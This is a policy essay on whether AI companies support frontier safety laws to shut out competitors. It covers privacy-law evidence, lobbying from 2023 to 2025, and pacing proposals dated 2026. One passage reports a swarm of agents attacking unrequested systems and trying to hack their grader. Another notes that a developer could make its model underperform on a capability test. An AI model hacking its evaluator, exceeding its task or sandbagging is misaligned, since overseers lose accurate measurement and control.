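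Laws about the uses of AI affect these companies directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such laws can burden the industry as much as laws about models, and often much more, because they raise compliance costs for the businesses that adopt AI. Their examples are the EU AI Act and several American state bills. A ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants may never have to read California's frontier law, but it could spend weeks dealing with a law on automated hiring. Evidence that "AI regulation" hurts small companies is often about such laws, and is of little use for judging frontier safety rules.

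The law is unclear on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The New York and Illinois texts count both the original training and any later fine-tuning towards 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adapts it with a tiny amount of extra computing. New York's definition suggests that the company has not trained a frontier model, because it covers a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The Illinois definition is less clear, because it covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." On the broader reading, a small fine-tuner would owe only the light duties. But a bank with $10 billion in revenue could have to write a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and might decide to rent a model from an incumbent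 instead.

The main duties also appear not to apply to hosting companies, which run other developers' models on their own machines. One New York enforcement clause refers to "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current filing, but only large frontier developers must file. A cautious host of open-weight models might still want legal advice about that clause, and might drop a model if its developer had not filed.

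### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how a costly digital law affects small and large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which became enforceable on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that websites hire to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, including the top 2,000 in each EU country, while appearing to be a user in France, and used software to record which vendors each site connected to.

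One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. The large vendors lost fewer customers. The economists measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares and runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, and by 25 percent among advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one of the two, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

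By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall market concentration had returned to their starting levels. A difference of about 6 percent in each remained only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR's help to large companies may have lasted longer than this recovery implies, because vendor use had been growing before the law and a return to the old level may hide a lasting loss. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old habits when they noticed the lack of fines. The study has no clean comparison group, so its one-week results are more reliable than its full-year results. It measures market shares, not prices, and even a market with a concentration index of 171 has a great many vendors.

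Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger and longer-lasting effects on mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47 percent.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The new apps that were never released matter more, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, and so the law discouraged successful apps as well as failures. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the drop in new apps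 would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third, without counting any benefit from better privacy.

They also surveyed 650 German app developers, of whom 85 percent complained of administrative burdens and 48 percent of additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the harm.

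The size of these effects is open to doubt. The GDPR applied to apps worldwide if they handled Europeans' data, so the economists could not find a good group of unaffected apps for comparison. The number of new apps had also begun to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, and they cite a similar fall in Apple's store as a sign that Google's own policies were not the cause. But the number of new apps might also have fallen in both stores if developers worldwide were running out of ideas. The study also did not compare small companies with large ones. It counted apps, and an app with no users can belong to a large company.

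### How far the privacy evidence applies to AI

The GDPR has no equivalent of the $500 million exemption. It covers any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, and its top fine is 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For a company with €5 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is four times its annual revenue. The GDPR studies are therefore better guides to an AI law that covers developers of all sizes than to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

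The privacy law also cut companies' income. Developers needed users' consent to keep processing their data, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't restrict a developer's product in this way. So the apps study probably overstates the effect a disclosure law would have on AI start-ups, though it might be a fair guide to a law that limited what they could sell.

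The study of website vendors applies more directly, because Google gained when websites chose to drop small vendors, though regulators hadn't ordered them to. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites may have thought large vendors had better products or were legally safer. Exempting small companies from a rule doesn't prevent customers from making this choice, and could even encourage it. In 2029, a hospital might be choosing between an AI model from a company with a published safety framework and a yearly audit, and one from a start-up that the law exempts from both. The hospital's lawyers would probably prefer the first, even if the start-up's model were just as safe. The start-up could buy a voluntary audit, but then it would be paying a cost that the exemption was supposed to spare it.

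Nobody has yet shown that AI customers behave this way, and there has been little time to find out because only one of the state laws is in force. Still, an incumbent might gain more from customers' caution than from its rivals' compliance costs.

### Training costs more than compliance

A company only has to worry about the cost of a frontier safety law if it trains a frontier model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A duty that costs $5 million would add 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million model. Investors willing to risk $500 million will seldom refuse to risk $505 million. Amodei also blames the cost of computing for the concentration of economic power in AI. The prices support this view, though it is convenient for his company, which has been accused of wanting rules that would concentrate that power.

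Kahn makes a related point about restaurants. Large chains probably find health and labour rules easier to comply with than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that an industry can have rules that favour large companies and still have plenty of small ones. It can't show that AI would stay competitive, because a restaurant is cheap to open compared with a frontier laboratory. Frontier AI would have few competitors even without any rules.

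Delay hurts companies with a single product most, so a rule that makes developers wait could be a much higher barrier than one that requires paperwork. Suppose a challenger has borrowed $500 million at 12 percent interest to train its only model. Each month it waits for a licence costs $5 million in interest, as much as the invented law costs in a year, while the model gets older. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, so the premise that AI rules burden smaller rivals more is much more plausible for licensing than for the laws states have passed so far.

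Compliance costs are also larger relative to training costs for a developer that follows the frontier cheaply, for instance by training a smaller model that does most of what the largest ones can do. If its model cost $20 million, a $5 million duty would add a quarter to its costs in the first year. Such developers may be the incumbents' most troublesome competitors, because they push prices down. Their models may well fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still exceed the European one. As computing gets cheaper, more of these models will pass the American threshold too. Their developers will then depend on the revenue test to keep their costs down, and a legislature could lower or remove that test without changing the rest of the law.

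## What frontier companies asked for and lobbied for, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, two of the largest AI companies asked for licensing, the kind of rule most likely to protect incumbents from challengers. They gave up nothing by asking, because Congress was not close to passing a licensing law. Over the next two years, legislators in the European Union, California and New York wrote actual rules, and the companies had to decide whether to support them.

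### The licensing calls of 2023

At the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Sam Altman whether the government should license tools such as OpenAI's. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, adding that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency. IBM's Christina Montgomery did not want an agency, but said that some tools might need a licence. Altman was more cautious in his written testimony, excerpted in *AI labs' statements on governance*. There he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements," and a registration system might only require a developer to notify the government.

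Four weeks later, OpenAI gave more detail in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), filed with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. OpenAI supported licences for future models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe." Licensees might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. Companies that supply computing power might need licences too.

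This wording counts against the moat argument, because such a licence would burden the leading company first. Suppose regulators had found GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to be safe. A challenger could then have built a model as good as GPT-4 without a licence, while OpenAI would have needed one for anything better. Once that better model had also proved safe, challengers could have matched it without a licence. But OpenAI left most of the design undecided, and the filing also called computing power a promising basis for deciding whom to regulate. A fixed computing threshold would apply to every challenger that reached it.

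Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published a fuller plan nine days after the hearing. *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's proposal and set out different rules for three layers of the industry. Existing law would cover applications. Developers of "highly capable" models would need a licence, with advance notice of large training runs, testing by internal and external experts, and several checkpoints along the way. The data centres that ran these models would also need licences.

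The data-centre licence looks more like a barrier to competitors than anything in OpenAI's filing. Microsoft already ran large data centres, including one in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips that it had built exclusively for OpenAI. A smaller cloud company would have had to qualify for a new licence before it could compete for this work. The plan would also have been very hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can run outside a licensed data centre. Microsoft said it wanted to cover only a small number of models and leave the existing "rich ecosystem" alone. It also offered to help governments set the threshold and the licence requirements.

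Microsoft kept up its support through 2023. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with an independent oversight body that would license AI models and uses. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported that approach. A month later the company backed a coordinated global licensing regime, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). The senators' framework was only an outline, and Congress never turned it into law, so Microsoft never had to decide whether to accept the details.

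Google disagreed with both companies. In its NTIA filing, quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to "a 'Department of AI.'" Under this plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise the agencies that already regulate banks, hospitals and other industries. The plan's weakness, as Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out, is that NIST has no power to enforce rules. Google later moved some way towards a specialised regulator when it suggested, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, an industry-funded body for frontier AI under federal oversight.

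In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), Anthropic made some requests that would have worked much like licensing, though it did not ask for licences by name. It asked the government to make developers register large training runs confidentially before starting them. It also wanted outside experts to attack each advanced model in search of dangerous behaviour ("red teaming") before the developer could release it. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

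Anthropic attached conditions. It wanted the government to first make sure good outside testers existed, because nearly all the people with the necessary skills worked at private AI laboratories. It wanted audits to be "lightweight" enough not to damage American competitiveness, and it did not want the law to make developers solely liable for harm their customers cause. It also asked for guidance on how competitors could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. A company would need that guidance whether it wanted shared restraint or hoped to form a cartel.

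These filings are good evidence of what companies were willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of how they influence policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical comments. It did not cover private meetings, which mattered a great deal in Brussels.

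### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because customers could use them for almost anything. Legislators therefore had to decide whether the high-risk duties would fall on the company that made the model or only on the customer who put it to a high-risk use.

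OpenAI wanted its customers to bear the obligations for high-risk AI. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page paper the company had sent to European officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed models as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

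OpenAI got much of this. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment on human-like content. It created a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported. It is hard to tell how much of the result OpenAI caused, since Google and Microsoft were making the same argument with far more lobbyists.

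This lobbying was compatible with Altman's speeches in favour of regulation, though critics contrasted the two. The AI Act would have put heavy duties on GPT-3, which OpenAI considered fairly safe, whereas Altman proposed licences for more powerful models that did not yet exist. The combination was still convenient for OpenAI, because it meant strict rules for future products and lenient ones for products already on sale. When the European rules came close to applying, Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning.

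Microsoft's positions in the United States and Europe are harder to reconcile. Its American plan called for external experts to test highly capable models before release. Its European requests appear in *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The commentary is hostile to the companies, but the report quotes position papers they sent to European governments. The European Parliament's text involved independent experts in checking foundation models. A few months after publishing its American plan, Microsoft asked governments to "remov[e] references to independent experts" and to exempt models that were not on the market.

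By October, the negotiators were considering a stricter tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft argued that the law should cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted to drop the tier. By one estimate, the tier would have covered about ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Google's opposition fits the moat theory, because a company seeking a moat would not want rules that applied only to itself and its largest competitors. Microsoft's position does not fit, because it would have freed smaller rivals from duties that Microsoft would still have had.

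Google, Microsoft and Meta also all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material and wanted to drop or soften a duty to report environmental impact. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The companies also had easy access to the Commission. Its senior officials had held 97 meetings on AI in 2023 by the time of the investigation, 84 of them with companies and trade associations.

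### Mistral and its allies

The strongest attack on the model rules came from much smaller companies. Mistral, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023, had 22 employees at the end of that year. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to a programming language in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language just because somebody could write malware in it. He said they should likewise regulate what people do with AI models, not the models themselves.

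Mistral had unusually good political connections. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, who had called for more regulation of AI as a minister. O also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies attacking the Act. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and lobbied for rules that covered only applications. The founder of the French start-up Dust said after a dinner with President Macron that the state had announced something he had suggested a week earlier.

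In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly rejected binding rules for foundation models (Fortune, 2023). They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The European Parliament refused to drop the rules entirely, and the December deal kept minimum duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those above 10²⁵ operations. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) called the minimum standards extremely weak and thought that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, would exceed that threshold.

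Mensch then told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. In March 2025, he called European AI regulation premature but "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral had fought the rules when they might have covered it, but accepted them once the strict part applied mainly to its American rivals.

The moat theory predicts that small companies will resist compliance costs, as Mistral did, and that incumbents will defend the rules. But in Brussels the incumbents were mostly on Mistral's side. Corporate Europe Observatory cites people involved in the negotiations who noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the lobbying for them. Mistral may also have been less of an outsider than it seemed. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership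 with Microsoft while it lobbied. In February 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest €15 million. That is small beside the $415 million Mistral had just raised from other investors, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft was directing the campaign.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first American bill that would have put serious duties on frontier developers and had a real chance of becoming law. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack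 on infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

This rule was milder than a licensing requirement. Developers would have assessed the risks of their own models and would not have needed official approval to release them. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise what the bill did. Google and Meta had already written to Wiener with objections. Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

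Anthropic's first position was "support if amended." In a July letter it asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to let the state penalise developers only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and to face liability if poor plans contributed to a disaster. The legislature dropped the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then sent Governor Gavin Newsom a favourable letter that stopped short of endorsing the bill. He wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but that the company was not certain of this.

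Elon Musk, whose company xAI was racing to catch up with OpenAI, was less hesitant. He called the decision tough but wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the threshold that protected small developers by limiting the bill to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

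Companies' positions on SB 1047 only partly fit the theory that large companies support rules because the rules burden their rivals. Meta's opposition fits, but OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, though they could easily have paid for auditors and safety protocols. Because they kept their best models on their own servers, the bill would also have burdened them less than it burdened Meta, whose free models competed with their paid ones. Musk's support doesn't fit either, since xAI was a challenger just large enough for the bill to cover, and under the theory such a company should fear compliance costs most.

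A defender of the moat theory could reply that the bill offered large companies little protection from competitors. It exempted any company whose model cost less than $100 million to train and added little to the costs of the rest, so it would probably have driven nobody out of the market. That reply is consistent with the economics of fixed costs, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that large companies will generally defend AI safety rules. On this view, they would defend only rules that remove a competitor, and SB 1047's drafters had tried to avoid writing such a rule.

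### The positions of 2025

OpenAI had told California that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI responded in March 2025 by proposing a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the government on testing and security and receive protection from state AI laws in return. The proposal did not include licensing. In May, Altman, who had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency two years earlier, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI models would be "disastrous."

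Like OpenAI, Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development," according to TipRanks' *Google comments on U.S. AI Action Plan, says invest in AI*. Anthropic's submission focused on tighter chip export controls and the government's own ability to test models. The submission also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because stricter export controls would have hurt its Chinese competitors. Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

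Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal standard. OpenAI did not endorse it. In an August letter, it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if the company had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

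New York's RAISE Act shows how a bill's content can affect company support. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised it as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. By December, Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support, and both called for a federal law.

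In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with its mandatory duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, though Google complained that parts of the code could slow down European AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

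Signing the code is weak evidence that a company likes the Act, because a company that refused would still have to comply with the Act and might face closer scrutiny. Mistral signed in the same month that Mensch joined other European executives in asking Brussels to pause the Act for two years.

| Company | Proposal | Stated position | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act (2022) | Supported its aims | Keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class |
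| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Federal rules instead |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Did not endorse | Accept the EU code or a federal testing agreement as compliance |
| Microsoft | EU AI Act (2023) | Welcomed the Parliament's narrower approach | Remove independent experts; cover only the most capable models |
| Google | EU AI Act (2023) | Opposed the top tier | Cover only the most capable models in high-risk uses |
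| Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed | Less responsibility for what others do with open-weight models |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | No new agency; penalties only for actual or imminent catastrophes |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed | None as a condition; preferred a federal standard |
| xAI (Musk) | SB 1047 | Supported | None stated |
| Mistral | EU AI Act (2023) | Opposed rules on models | Regulate uses only |

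### Which motives fit

Most of OpenAI's record best fits a motive of avoiding harsher rules. It resisted the high-risk class in 2022, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked the federal government for protection from state laws in 2025, and backed RAISE once the bill had become mild. The exception is Altman's 2023 call for licensing. He may have believed in it, hoped it would protect OpenAI from new competitors, or wanted every competitor under the same restraint. OpenAI's support for licensing lasted less than two years and never extended to a bill, so a coalition could not have counted on the company to defend a licensing law in 2025.

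A desire to keep out competitors is most plausible as a motive for Microsoft, because its 2023 plan would have required licences in a business where it was already a leader. But the evidence is mixed. Microsoft's later proposal in Brussels would have helped smaller developers, and because it sells AI to banks and governments, it also has an obvious interest in public trust, which a government licence might provide.

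Google consistently preferred existing regulators and lighter duties. Until it proposed a frontier body of its own, it gave little support that needed explaining, and its request for preemption suggests it wanted to avoid stricter state rules. Meta mostly opposed rules that would have been especially burdensome for open-weight models, and its opposition can be explained without any of the five motives for supporting regulation.

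Anthropic's record fits the motives of shared restraint and belief in the danger better than the other companies' records do. It asked for mandatory outside testing in 2023, before any American legislature had proposed it for frontier models, and it was fairly favourable to SB 1047, which its main competitors were fighting. But the amendments it sought would all have reduced the state's power over Anthropic as well as everyone else. Its endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence, because any of the five motives could lead a company to endorse a mild disclosure law.

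Musk had warned about AI for years, so the simplest explanation for his support of SB 1047 is that he believed AI was dangerous. He was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI and may have been happy to see it regulated. Mistral's costs are enough to explain its conduct.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts, who also worried less about rules that shield large companies from competitors than about weak rules. Their main concern was that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The record from 2023 to 2025 supports that concern more than the hope that large companies will defend demanding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both came to support state laws, but only after legislators had removed the provisions that could have stopped a model's release.

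## The 2026 calls for binding limits

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic supported state laws that made them publish safety plans and report serious incidents but left them free to release any model. During 2026, both companies asked for rules that could stop them from releasing a model.

### Testing before release

Anthropic made the first of these calls in June, with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wrote that disclosure laws had suited 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, and a detailed law might have made companies work hard on the wrong problems. He had expected disclosure to provide the evidence for a more precise law later, and he thought that evidence now existed, above all because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security.

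Amodei based his proposal for the new law on the Federal Aviation Administration. Every AI model above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism.

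This is close to licensing. Under a licence, a company cannot release a model until the government approves it, whereas Amodei described a power to block a model after the test. A challenger might hardly notice the difference, since it would have to wait for the test either way. Amodei also based the threshold on computing power and did not mention the revenue test that exempts young companies under the state laws. A company that wanted protection from new competitors would therefore have more reason to like this proposal than California's SB 53.

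But a wish to avoid harsher rules doesn't explain the June essay well, because Amodei asked for more than either President Trump's executive order or OpenAI's plan did. The order, signed on June 2, set up only a voluntary review before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The first element of OpenAI's plan, published that week, was a federal law built from recent and pending state laws, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Other parts of Amodei's essay suited Anthropic better, such as tighter controls on chip exports to China and faster approval of drugs developed with AI.

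### September 12

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

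Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to halt training. He also thought that American companies would lose their lead over China if they slowed down by more than the length of that lead.

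*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other AI leaders responded within nine hours of Amodei publishing at 10 a.m. An hour after he published, Elon Musk, whose AI company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

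The companies had endorsed slowing down, but nobody had said by how much. They were also under political pressure. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That motive is much more plausible for the September endorsements than for Amodei's June essay.

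Late that night, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, the call for binding limits would clearly be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing."

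Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. A signatory that dismissed its outside evaluators would break a promise but no law. The accord therefore isn't a restriction, and it can't show whether companies defend restrictions. It might even delay one. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed too, but he told reporters that the accord was only "a start," and its text mentions possible future laws.

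Signing is weak evidence of a company's motives. Refusing would have meant publicly turning down a president, and the page committed signers to less than Anthropic had already promised to do alone.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

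1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test and audit the models.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement.
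5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole, holding back models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Suppose a company finishes training a much better model on March 1. With a 60-day wait, the company could sell the model at once, subject to the other rules, but its researchers could not use it to help build the next one until April 30.

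In June, Amodei had written about a government veto over releases. He now wanted the veto to cover training and internal use as well, under a defined administrative process, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). This would close a large gap, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous model off the market and still use it to speed up its own research. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the veto but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate with China.

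Two other requests count against the idea that Anthropic wanted legal protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, however, would have overridden three state laws. Amodei also wrote that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had complied with every AI rule, so compliance would not be a full defense in court.

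### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown could freeze the leading companies' position. Whether it would may depend on the type of limit. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. A law that made both work at half speed would double the lead to twelve months, because the follower would need that long to reach the leader's present level. But if the law capped capability at the leader's present level, the follower would catch up in six months.

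Amodei's waiting period could narrow the leader's advantage or preserve it. If it applied only to models better than any in existence, the leader would wait while its rivals kept working. If it applied to each company's best model, every company would wait and their ranking would probably stay the same. How Anthropic would draft this clause would therefore be evidence of whether it is seeking protection from competitors.

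On the same day, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on AI capabilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They put forward two principles, quoted in Downes (2026). There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

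To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.1 scores 10, and one that gives it 0.2 scores 5, so lower scores are better. The score depends on the text, so companies would have to agree on a common test. A developer close to the limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on that test.

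A ceiling would bind OpenAI before almost anyone else, so it fits the moat theory poorly. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh for a first outline, but publishing it has not yet committed OpenAI to any particular restraint. Altman's reversal on licensing between 2023 and 2025 is also a reason for caution.

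### What the companies gave up

Sacks's dare was a reasonable test, because a company that only wants a law to hold back its rivals has little reason to restrain itself first. Both companies did slow down to some extent, and the table lists what they did.

| Voluntary step | Reason | Cost | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Its pledge of September 12 | Some secrecy, but little delay | Training and releases |
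| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | It raised its own standards for security and alignment | By Lifland's model, two to three days' delay to dangerous capabilities | Other research; sales of existing models |
| Anthropic tries out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | A first step towards the legal speed limit | By Lifland's model, about two weeks' delay to fully automated AI research, if Anthropic keeps it up | Sales; research with older models |
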